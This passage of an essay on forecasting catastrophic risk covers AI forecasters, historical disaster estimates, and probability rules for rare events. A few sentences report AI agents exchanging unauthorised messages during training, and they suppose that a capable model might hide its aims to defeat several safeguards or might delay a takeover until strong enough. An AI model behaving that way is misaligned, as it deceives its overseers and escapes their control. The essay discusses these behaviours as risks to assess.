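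By July 2026 several AI systems had caught up with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the platform questions, which no AI system had done before. "Parity" here means that a statistical test found no significant difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters. If they were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time, so the result is consistent with equal skill but doesn't prove it.

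*Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. Its publisher, Good Judgment, has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its main objection is sound. The superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in July 2024, so the institute has to estimate how well they would have done since. They also mostly worked alone, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and keep updating their forecasts, which makes them more accurate. The institute acknowledged that its estimate becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

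Metaculus compares people and AI systems every season, so the human baseline stays current. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier, the gap was 20 points. The four best individual forecasters were still human.

A team of all 274 bots did much worse, losing to the professionals by about 12 points per question. So on short-range questions, a few strong systems forecast better than a large crowd of mixed quality. This is a reason to give AIRO's four models more weight than Kauk's 241, although other systems achieved that record. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models are about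 six months behind such specialised systems.

### Copying

An AI system can score well by repeating a good estimate it has seen. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated almost perfectly (0.994) with the market prices it was shown. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026 and found that none had reliably beaten the price it was given. The platform questions therefore provide little evidence that AI systems can improve on existing estimates. This result doesn't show that AI is worse than people, because the superforecasters' median hadn't reliably beaten the price either.

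The existing estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe come from published surveys, panels and personal guesses. In Kauk's study, 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and other answers may have drawn on such sources without mentioning them. Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements, and that developers' training choices may also have shaped them.

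AIRO's models can look up the published numbers, including wrong ones. In its launch post, the institute attributed a 25% estimate of human extinction to Dario Amodei, although he had not said that his 25% meant extinction. Any model that read the post could repeat the mistake.

AIRO's 6% is well above the human panel's 2%, and Kauk's 10% matches neither the median nor the mean of the AI researchers' answers, so neither result is a simple copy of one source. But a blend of many published estimates would also differ from each of them, and 10% is close to several of the best known, such as Toby Ord's one in ten and the lower end of Geoffrey Hinton's range. Someone who averages human estimates and then adds the AI models' answers as new evidence is probably counting some opinions twice.

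### From short-range questions to unprecedented events

Robert de Neufville helped compile the list of 14 routes to nuclear war and now works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company. In 2025 he thought that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that he changed his mind because an AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour. It can therefore base almost every part of a forecast on past frequencies and detailed analysis. For a question about Ethiopia, Preseen's system read official election results in Amharic.

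That advantage is much smaller for an event that has never happened. An AI system can find published accounts of the 1983 false alarm, but there is no data on how often a superintelligence escapes human control. Superforecasters quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also say that AI does well where there is plenty of data and struggles with geopolitical questions where there is little.

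ForecastBench's scoring also makes errors in small probabilities hard to see because it uses the Brier score, which squares each error. If an event has a true probability of 5% and a forecaster gives 0.5%, the average penalty for the mistake is (0.05 - 0.005)², or about 0.002. By comparison, GPT-4.5's score in October 2025 was 0.101. A system could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten about rare disasters with almost no effect on its ranking.

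There is also evidence that AI models are weak at forecasting AI in particular. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. By November AI had helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Some experts Alexander spoke to doubt that forecasters generally underestimate AI progress. If they do, AIRO's figures are probably too low, since its models forecast more danger if progress is faster.

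In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes testing AI forecasters on events that are related to catastrophe but happen more often. For example, they could predict how much a new model will speed up the training of other models, or how often biosecurity will fail without causing a disaster. These forecasts can be scored within months and compared with superforecasters' answers to the same questions.

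Abaluck would also give the forecasting models read-only access to AI companies' code, training runs and research notes. AIRO's models search the web, where important evidence can appear late. For example, OpenAI's agents began exchanging unauthorised messages during training in May 2026, but a model searching the web that month could not have found this.

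## What became of earlier calculations of unlikely disasters

It will be decades before anyone can check a forecast of extinction, whether by a person or an AI model. But experts have calculated small chances of disaster before, and later events or better measurements have tested some of those estimates. Their record is mixed, and one of the most famous numbers probably never came from a calculation.

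### Setting fire to the air

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss atomic bombs. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the explosion could ignite the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If the bomb started this reaction, the heat might spread it through the surrounding air and around the world. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to warn his superior, Arthur Compton.

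A fusion fire can spread through the air only if fusion supplies energy faster than X-rays carry it away. Fusion heats the nuclei, which pass energy to electrons, and the fast electrons give off X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes. Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, made the first estimate and found ignition extremely unlikely.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up a fuller argument in 1946, a year after the first test, in a secret report for Los Alamos National Laboratory. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they chose pessimistic assumptions. Even then, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, shrank as the air got hotter. But by their figures, heating a ball of air 57 metres in radius to the most worrying temperature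 would take the complete fission of more than 1,000 tonnes of bomb material, compared with about one kilogram in the first test. They still called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

Later work confirmed the 1946 report's conclusion that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator in the early 1950s to measure the relevant reactions. Nitrogen fused less readily than the report had assumed. In 1979, physicists Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that even the oceans would burn only if they held 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and were ignited by a bomb of 20 million megatons. The largest bomb ever tested was about 50 megatons. These results are better evidence than the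 planet's survival, because no one would be here to observe the alternative (an observation selection effect).

The physicists overlooked one reaction, in which neutrons from the bombs turned nitrogen into radioactive carbon. By the 1960s, the tests had doubled the concentration of this carbon in the atmosphere. The reaction did not affect whether the atmosphere could ignite, but Michael Wiescher told Advanced Science News (*Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?*, 2024) that the early testers "just did not know how reliable their models and assumptions were".

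### Three in a million

Popular accounts often give the risk of ignition as three in a million. The number comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl S. Buck, who had interviewed Compton. According to the passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would have stopped the project if calculation had put the chance of vaporising the earth above about three in a million, and the result was "slightly less". Three in a million was therefore the highest risk Compton would accept, but in 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley cited it as the estimated risk. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

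Bethe denied that there had ever been such a probability. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote in reply to Dudley. In 1991 he told Horgan that Compton had not seen his calculations or Konopinski's.

The 1946 report supports Bethe, because it contains no probability and an energy balance cannot produce one. An energy balance gives the ratio between the energy a reaction releases and the energy it loses, and if the losses are larger, the fire goes out. If Compton's figure meant anything, it was a guess at the chance that the physicists had made a mistake.

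### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on March 1, 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The bomb's designers had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the actual yield was 15, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

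Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call false the usual explanation that the designers left out a reaction involving lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, had used that omission as an example of a model that was too narrow. The explanation sounded plausible because the best estimate of how readily lithium-7 produces tritium, a fuel for fusion, rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But when Los Alamos recalculated the explosion with modern computer codes, lithium-7 contributed little to the yield, and the weapons laboratory at Livermore got a similar result with its own codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other weakness, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme conditions, and think the real cause may never be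 fully understood.

A laboratory with excellent physicists and strong reasons to be careful got the yield wrong by a factor of two, and many experts then accepted the wrong explanation of the error for decades. The same laboratory was right that the atmosphere would not ignite. One reason may be that the ignition argument held even with pessimistic inputs, which left room for large errors, while the yield forecast had no such margin.

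### Reactors

In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a severe accident at a nuclear power station could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission, the government agency in charge, polled experts and put the chance at around one in a million for each year a reactor runs. It admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude", as the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts.

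The commission later paid for a proper calculation. A team led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent three years and about $4 million on it, using fault trees. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year and a person's annual chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion. It said the accident probabilities could be off by a factor of five either way. At the time, reactors of this type had run commercially for only about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. By the rule of three, that record could rule out only rates above about 1.5% per reactor-year, 300 times the study's figure, so the study's lower estimate depended on its model.

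Critics attacked the study, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a group to review it. The group praised the method but could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, and thought their margins of error were "greatly understated". In a policy statement of January 1979, the Commission accepted these findings, withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. Ten weeks later, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In its own history of the study, the Commission concedes that the summary had presented its low probabilities with an assurance that "belied its underlying uncertainty".

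*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compares such calculations with the worldwide record of 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. Even at one core melt per 10,000 reactor-years, twice the rate calculated in 1975, there should have been about one. There were three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011), or five core melts if each damaged reactor at Fukushima is counted separately. If one accident is expected, three or more would happen by chance about 8% of the time, so the record is only moderate evidence against the calculated rate.

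The evidence is stronger for large releases of radioactivity. A typical calculated rate was one in 100,000 reactor-years, which implies about 0.1 releases over the whole period. There were two, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, and at the calculated rate the chance of at least two was about 0.5%. The comparison is not entirely fair to the 1975 study, which covered American plants, because Chernobyl had a different design. But the reviewers had already identified the study's inability to quantify failures with a common cause as a likely cause of such errors. At Fukushima, one tsunami disabled the cooling of several reactors at once.

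*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that the number of accidents per reactor costing more than $20 million has fallen since the 1970s. But Fukushima alone accounted for nearly 60% of the damage from the 174 accidents in the paper's database, and the paper's model gives a 50% chance of another loss that large within 50 years, or about 1.4% a year. A decline in smaller accidents is therefore weak evidence about the risk of the largest ones.

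### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from engineers and the very low ones from managers. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

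The Space Shuttles flew 135 times before they were retired in 2011, and two of those flights ended in disaster. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of exactly two losses was 24%. If the risk was 1 in 100,000, the chance was less than one in a million.

This comparison is slightly biased towards the engineers, since Feynman collected their views after Challenger. The next 110 flights included one loss, Columbia in 2003. That result had a 37% chance at the engineers' rate and a 0.11% chance at the managers', so it still favours the engineers' rate by more than 300 to one. Estimates of the risk of nuclear war or AI takeover cannot be checked against anything like 110 trials.

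### Particle colliders

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven was built to smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Before it started running in 2000, some people feared that it might create a lump of "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of the same. Physicists replied that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it.

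That argument was incomplete because a lump created by a cosmic ray would race through the Moon, while a collider might leave one almost at rest. In 1999 Dar and two colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that hit each other in space. Any dangerous lumps from these collisions would slow down, end up in newly forming stars and make them explode. The three used the observed number of exploding stars to put the risk below two in a billion per year of collider operation. Another physicist, Adrian Kent, later found mistakes in how versions of the paper stated the probabilities.

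In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that Earth's survival was not enough to show that such disasters are rare, because of the same selection effect. They repaired the argument with a model of when planets form. If disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but Earth formed fairly late. This gave an upper limit on the risk of less than one in a trillion a year. Ord and colleagues note that the collider had already run for five years while its safety case relied on the flawed argument, although the corrected risk was lower than the original estimate.

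When CERN, the European physics laboratory, built the more powerful Large Hadron Collider, the main worry was that it might create a tiny black hole. Giddings and Mangano (2008) answered with three arguments, each of which matters only if the earlier ones fail:

1. Several physical theories predict that such a black hole would evaporate almost at once.
2. If it didn't evaporate, it should keep an electric charge. Black holes of this kind made by cosmic rays would then have stopped inside the Earth long ago, and the Earth is still here.
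3. If it was both stable and neutral, it would either grow too slowly to matter or grow so fast that cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Giddings and Mangano published no probability, but in a talk at Oxford Mangano spoke of one below 10^-40, which is a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a 1. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) argues against this that the chance that such a number is wrong is far larger than the number itself.

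### When the argument may be wrong

Ord and colleagues express that objection as a formula. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument about it is sound. A safety report can give only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The public wants to know P(X), the probability of the catastrophe itself. Since the argument is either sound or not, there are two cases to add:

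P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

Splitting each case into two steps and multiplying, as the step models do, gives:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The case where the argument is sound contributes 0.999 times one in a billion, or just under one in a billion. The case where it is flawed contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake.

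One in 1,000 is not a pessimistic guess for the rate of serious errors. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that between 0.1 and 1% of papers in medical journals would be retracted if every journal received the same scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2% of the time, even though lives are at stake. The risk of error also grows with the length of an argument. The 1999 collider paper had about 30 steps, and a one in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of error overall.

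An error can enter through the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was incomplete because nobody then knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Extra uncertainty is as likely to lower a middling risk estimate as to raise it, but it tends to raise an estimate of one in a billion, because almost any alternative is higher. Ord and colleagues also answer the objection that the rule would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't end the world. They argue that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause disaster.

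P(X|not A), the probability of the disaster if the argument against it is flawed, is harder to estimate. A flaw in the proof that air can't burn would not make air likely to burn, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to use. The one-in-a-million figure in the example is invented, as are the two numbers used to calculate it. The rule is useful for showing that a tiny estimate can't be taken at face value, but it doesn't reliably give a better one.

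### Extreme figures for AI and nuclear war

The table applies the rule to estimates from earlier sections. The two middle columns are invented.

| Stated probability | Chance the argument is flawed | Probability if it is flawed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from nuclear war, 1 in 1.8 billion a year (Grilo's model) | 10% | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| AI doom, 0.01% (LeCun's upper limit) | 5% | 2% | 0.11% |
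| AI takeover by 2070, 5% (Carlsmith in 2021) | 10% | 20% | 6.5% |
| AI doom, 99.999999% (Yampolskiy) | 1% | 50% | 99.5% |

Grilo's estimate rises about 1,800-fold, and his original number barely affects the result. If his model had given one in a trillion, the result would still be one in a million. For a reader who wants to know how likely nuclear war is to end humanity, the model's possible errors, such as its assumption about famine survivors, therefore matter more than its output.

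The rule works in the other direction for very high figures. Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.999999% gives humanity a one in 100 million chance of survival. If there is even a 1% chance that his argument is wrong, and humanity has an even chance of surviving in that case, its overall chance rises to one in 200. He could still be right that doom is very likely, but this uncertainty makes the last six nines of his estimate meaningless.

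The rule hardly changes Carlsmith's estimate. Probabilities between about 1% and 90% already leave plenty of room for error, so the rule gives little reason to revise most published estimates of p(doom). It also can't show whether AI or nuclear war is more dangerous.

PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that Tegmark proposed in 2025 that companies building superintelligence calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that they will lose control of it. The wartime physicists could calculate how much energy hot air gains and loses. Nobody has a comparable equation for an AI's goals, so a very low estimate of the Compton constant would deserve less trust than Bethe's result.

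A safer approach would be to build several independent arguments, as Giddings and Mangano did. Anthropic partly did this when it argued that its models of July 2026 were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, relying on the models' limited abilities as well as on safeguards and alignment training. If three such protections each had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in 1,000. But a model capable enough to hide its aims might get past all three for the same reason, as one tsunami got past several protections at Fukushima. The chance of all three failing could then be as high as 10%.

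## Why the estimates stay above zero for decades

In both 2016 and 2023, the typical AI researcher gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1970 and Philip Tetlock's nuclear experts in 1997 both put the risk of nuclear war or nuclear use at about 0.5% a year. No such catastrophe happened between the estimates, but even someone who followed the rules of probability exactly would lower these numbers very slowly. Each year without a catastrophe gives a little information about the risk of nuclear war, because the weapons already exist, but much less about the risk from superhuman AI, which has not arrived.

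### Living with a danger or passing through one

Nuclear war is a state risk, which adds up over time. The arrival of superhuman AI is a transition risk, and the size of such a risk generally doesn't depend on how long the change takes. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits this distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who called transition risks "step risks" before Toby Ord renamed them.

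*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares launching superintelligence to having heart surgery. A patient who puts off the operation faces a small risk every day, which accumulates, while one who has it faces a single large risk and is safer afterwards if it succeeds.

A transition can also leave a state risk behind. The invention of the atomic bomb was a transition, and the arsenals that followed have been a danger ever since.

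### What 81 quiet years do to a nuclear forecast

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is consistent with many annual rates of nuclear war. To make a forecast from this record, one also has to decide how plausible each rate was before considering it. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible.

The rule follows from a thought experiment about a line that runs from 0% on the left to 100% on the right. The true annual probability of nuclear war is a hidden mark at a random place on the line. Every year a dart lands at random on the line, and if it lands to the left of the mark, there is a war. If the mark is at 3%, this happens in 3% of years.

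After *n* quiet years, all *n* darts lie to the right of the mark, so the mark is the leftmost of *n* + 1 points. Next year's dart makes *n* + 2 points. Each new dart is as likely as any other point to be the leftmost, and a war happens only if it is:

P(war next year) = 1/(n + 2)

For a 50-year forecast, add 50 darts. There are now *n* + 51 points, and a war happens if the leftmost is one of the 50 new ones:

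P(war within 50 years) = 50/(n + 51)

| Quiet years so far | War next year | War within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 98% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 82% |
| 40 | 2.4% | 55% |
| 81 | 1.2% | 38% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 20% |
| 450 | 0.2% | 10% |

In 1985, the rule would have given a 55% chance of nuclear war within 50 years. In 2026, it gives 38%. The 41 years between more than doubled the record without nuclear war but lowered the estimate by less than a third. The estimate would fall to 10% only if there were no nuclear war until about 2395.

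The rule assumes that the true risk is the same every year, which is doubtful for a period that includes the Cuban missile crisis. Its result also depends on the unit of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single observation and gets a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade, while the other treats it as ten yearly observations and gets 48%. Sevilla and Erdil's corrected formula removes this inconsistency but hardly changes the estimate for nuclear war, which is still 38%.

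The starting assumption matters much more. With no years on record, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of war in the first year. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that by the same logic the Gherkin, a London office tower, had a 50% chance of collapsing in its first year. People usually know enough to start lower. The essay suggests adding *M* imaginary quiet years to the *n* observed ones, with *M* chosen to give a sensible probability for the first year. The chance of war within the next 50 years is then 50/(*n* + *M* + 51).

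| Chance of war in the first year | 50-year forecast at the start | After 40 quiet years | After 81 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (Laplace) | 98% | 55% | 38% |
| 1% (M = 98) | 34% | 26% | 22% |
| 0.1% (M = 998) | 4.8% | 4.6% | 4.4% |

A lower initial estimate gives a lower forecast, but also one that falls more slowly. Someone who thought from the beginning that nuclear war had a one in 1,000 chance each year has learned almost nothing from 81 years without one, because they already expected that outcome.

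Surviving a very dangerous moment is stronger evidence. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, averaged President Kennedy's and McGeorge Bundy's views of the Cuban missile crisis and got a 21.3% chance of nuclear war. He assumed that a war would have needed a major provocation, such as an American invasion of Cuba, and that half of these provocations would have led to war. Since no invasion took place, he lowered his estimate to 11.5%. That is a large drop for less than two weeks of peace, but the new estimate is still more than half of the original.

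Counting a single false alarm can more than double an estimate of nuclear risk. In Lundgren's model of accidents and false alarms, the risk of nuclear war during the Cold War was 34.9%. Without the false alarm that Stanislav Petrov reported in 1983, it was 14.6%. The gap depends on Lundgren's decision to count the alarm as a genuine mistake by the Soviet command, although Petrov told his superiors that it was false.

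### Why waiting reveals less about AI

In a simple model of transition risk, superhuman AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year until it does, and its arrival has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. The chance that it arrives within ten years is 1 - 0.9^10, or about 65%. Multiplying by 10% gives about a 6.5% chance of catastrophe in the next decade.

If ten years pass without superhuman AI, its annual chance of arrival is still 10%, and so is the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe once it arrives. The forecast risk for the next decade is therefore 6.5% again, as it would be after 50 years. The estimate doesn't fall because nobody has yet built superhuman AI and learned whether it leads to catastrophe.

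A forecast with a fixed deadline behaves differently, because the time left gets shorter. Each row of the table assumes that superhuman AI has not arrived yet.

| Years left until the deadline | Catastrophe, if arrival has a 10% chance each year | Catastrophe, if arrival has a 2% chance each year |
|---|---|---|
| 74 (from now to 2100) | 10.0% | 7.8% |
| 50 | 9.9% | 6.4% |
| 20 | 8.8% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 6.5% | 1.8% |
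| 1 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

Someone who expects superhuman AI soon has little reason to lower a forecast for 2100 until late in the century, while someone who expects it to take decades should start much earlier. In this model, a p(doom) with no deadline stays at 10% until superhuman AI arrives.

Both halves of the model are too simple. Nobody knows the annual chance of arrival, and a long wait is some evidence that it is low. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains a method that treats each calendar year as an attempt to build human-level AI, with a constant but unknown chance of success. The method then applies a generalised version of Laplace's rule. The original rule's starting probability is too high here as well, as Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* argues. But a constant chance is hard to defend when each year's models are much stronger than the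 last. A year without superhuman AI may still leave developers closer to building it, so the annual chance could rise during the wait.

The danger on arrival can also change. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that a delay gives researchers more time to work on alignment but leaves humanity exposed to other dangers for longer. If ten years of research halved the danger to 5%, the next decade's forecast would be 3.3%. If competition between companies doubled it to 20%, the forecast would be 13%. In both cases the forecast changes mainly because of what people did during the decade, and very little because the decade was uneventful.

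### After a safe arrival

If superhuman AI arrived and everyone knew it was safe, the model's 10% would drop to zero at once. The nuclear forecast could not drop like this while the arsenals exist.

In practice, people might not know for years whether they were safe. Suppose that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10%, and that half of these catastrophes would come more than five years after the AI arrives, because it would wait until it was strong enough. Five years after arrival, 90 of every 100 such worlds would be safe, five would already have met disaster and five would still be heading for it. People in the 95 surviving worlds should then put their risk at 5 in 95, or 5.3%.

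People also disagree about which dangers would remain after the transition. Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence to help governments avoid war and to counter new bioweapons, so its safe arrival could also lower the nuclear forecast. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks the main danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, together with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, rather than a rogue system. A perfectly obedient AI could still help someone build a terrible weapon, and that risk would last as long as people had access to such systems.

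*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models two versions of a lasting danger after the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that speeds up economic growth enormously. In one, the annual risk of extinction rises by the same amount each year while the economy grows exponentially. In the other, it rises towards a ceiling. To illustrate with invented numbers, an annual risk that started at 0.01% and grew by 0.01 percentage points each year would reach only 1% after a century, but the cumulative risk by then would be about 40%. If the annual risk levelled off at 0.1% instead, the cumulative risk over a century would be a little under 10%.

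Nielsen's worry seems well founded for the years just after powerful AI arrives safely, when many people might have it and few would have defences. Whether the worry holds for longer depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and the answer to that question is an assumption in these models.

### Why a forecast should not start at zero

Bayes' rule updates odds by multiplying them, so odds of zero stay at zero whatever the evidence. Someone who gave AI no chance of escaping human control would have to keep that estimate even if they saw it happen. Statisticians call the advice to avoid such certainty Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who begged the Church of Scotland in 1650 to consider that it might be mistaken.

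Laplace's rule in effect adds one imaginary war and one imaginary quiet year to the record. Sevilla and Erdil explain that this keeps the forecast for an event that has never happened above zero.

This is an argument against an estimate of zero, but it doesn't support an estimate of 5% or even 0.1%, because one in a trillion is also above zero. Lila Ibrahim said the risk of extinction from AI is "not zero", which is also true of almost any disaster a person could describe.

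There is another reason why estimates do not simply drift downwards. If a forecaster expects their probability for a particular event to be lower on average next year, they should lower it today. In the transition model, a forecaster who gives a 10% chance that superhuman AI ever causes a catastrophe faces three possibilities:

| Situation in ten years | Chance of it | p(doom) by then |
|---|---|---|
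| Superhuman AI has not arrived | 34.9% | 10% |
| It has arrived safely | 58.6% | 0% |
| It has caused a catastrophe | 6.5% | 100% |

The numbers in the last column average 10% when weighted by their probabilities. The forecaster should therefore give 10% now, even while thinking that their p(doom) will more likely than not be zero in ten years. This reasoning applies only to forecasts of a fixed event. A forecast for "the next ten years" can fall predictably because it covers a different decade each time someone makes it.

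Rounding probably also keeps published estimates steady. Laplace's rule currently gives a 10.9% chance of nuclear war within ten years. A specialist who followed the rule and rounded to the nearest 5% would keep answering 10% for another 42 years without nuclear war before switching to 5%. Rounding may partly explain why the AI researchers' median stayed at 5%, since someone whose belief fell from 5% to 4% might well write 5% again.

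Some survey answers may hardly be estimates. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, looked at the 79 replies to Senator Lugar's question about the probability of a nuclear attack within ten years. They ranged from 0 to 100%, with an odd peak between 50 and 59% that the survey did not explain. Perhaps some people answered 50% because they had no idea. If so, a decade without an attack would not lower their answers, because they would still not know how likely an attack was.

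### Only a falling risk lets a civilisation last

A civilisation that faces a low annual risk is likely to survive a decade, but not to last indefinitely. At a steady 1% a year, 63% of civilisations would be lost within a century. At 0.1%, losing the same share would take about 1,000 years. Scouras makes the general point that if the annual risk of nuclear war never decreases, war becomes nearly certain over enough years.

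If the annual risk keeps falling fast enough, the total risk stays well below 100%, even over an unlimited time. For example, if the risk is 1% a year for the first ten years and halves every decade after that, the first four decades contribute roughly 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 percentage points, and the total never exceeds 20. The exact calculation gives an 82% chance of surviving forever, with more than half of the risk in the first ten years.

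*What is existential security?* quotes a slower example from Ord's book *The Precipice*. If existential risk stayed at 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, about 5% of the time it has existed so far. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81% and so on, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. The post adds that a constant risk could be acceptable if it were tiny and the future had an end. A risk of one in 100 trillion per year would add up to only 1% over a trillion years.

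In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) give the chance of surviving as e^(-X), where *X* is the sum of the risk rates over all future time. Survival is possible only if *X* is finite.

A risk can fall forever and still fail this test. Under Laplace's rule, for example, the forecast drops after every quiet year, yet nuclear war is still certain in the end. With *t* in place of 50, the chance of war within *t* years is *t*/(*n* + *t* + 1), which approaches 100% as *t* grows. This happens because the rule assumes the true risk is constant, so quiet years lower only the forecaster's estimate of it.

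### Is this a time of perils?

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that every civilisation with advanced technology might pass through a "time of perils", when it can destroy itself and has not yet learned how to avoid doing so. Ord holds a similar view. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he said the dangerous period began with the atomic bomb, which made human activity a greater threat to humanity than nature for the first time. He believed that no later period would be as dangerous. On this view, today's risks can be high without dooming humanity, because they will fall once the dangerous period ends.

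The philosopher David Thorstad questions the assumption that extinction risk will fall. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that people need this assumption if they believe both that the risk is high and that reducing it is enormously valuable. If the risk is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to survive only about four more centuries, so saving it from one danger preserves only a short future. At 0.1% per century, it can expect to survive nearly 1,000.

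In Thorstad's model of a time of perils, the risk is 20% per century at first and later drops. He calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth. If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1% per century, the cut is worth 16 centuries of human life at today's value. If the risk falls only to 1%, the cut is worth 1.6 centuries, and if the danger lasts 50 centuries, it is worth a tenth of a century. So in this model, the cut is worth many centuries only if the perilous period is short and the world after it is very safe.

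Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting the risk to fall so much unconvincing. Pessimists think the risk is high because new technology is so destructive, but future technology will presumably be more powerful still. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad replies that neither explains how this would reduce the risk so much. He also argues that the largest nations each already hold at least 5% of the world's people, so a united world would have at most about 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction as each of them has now.

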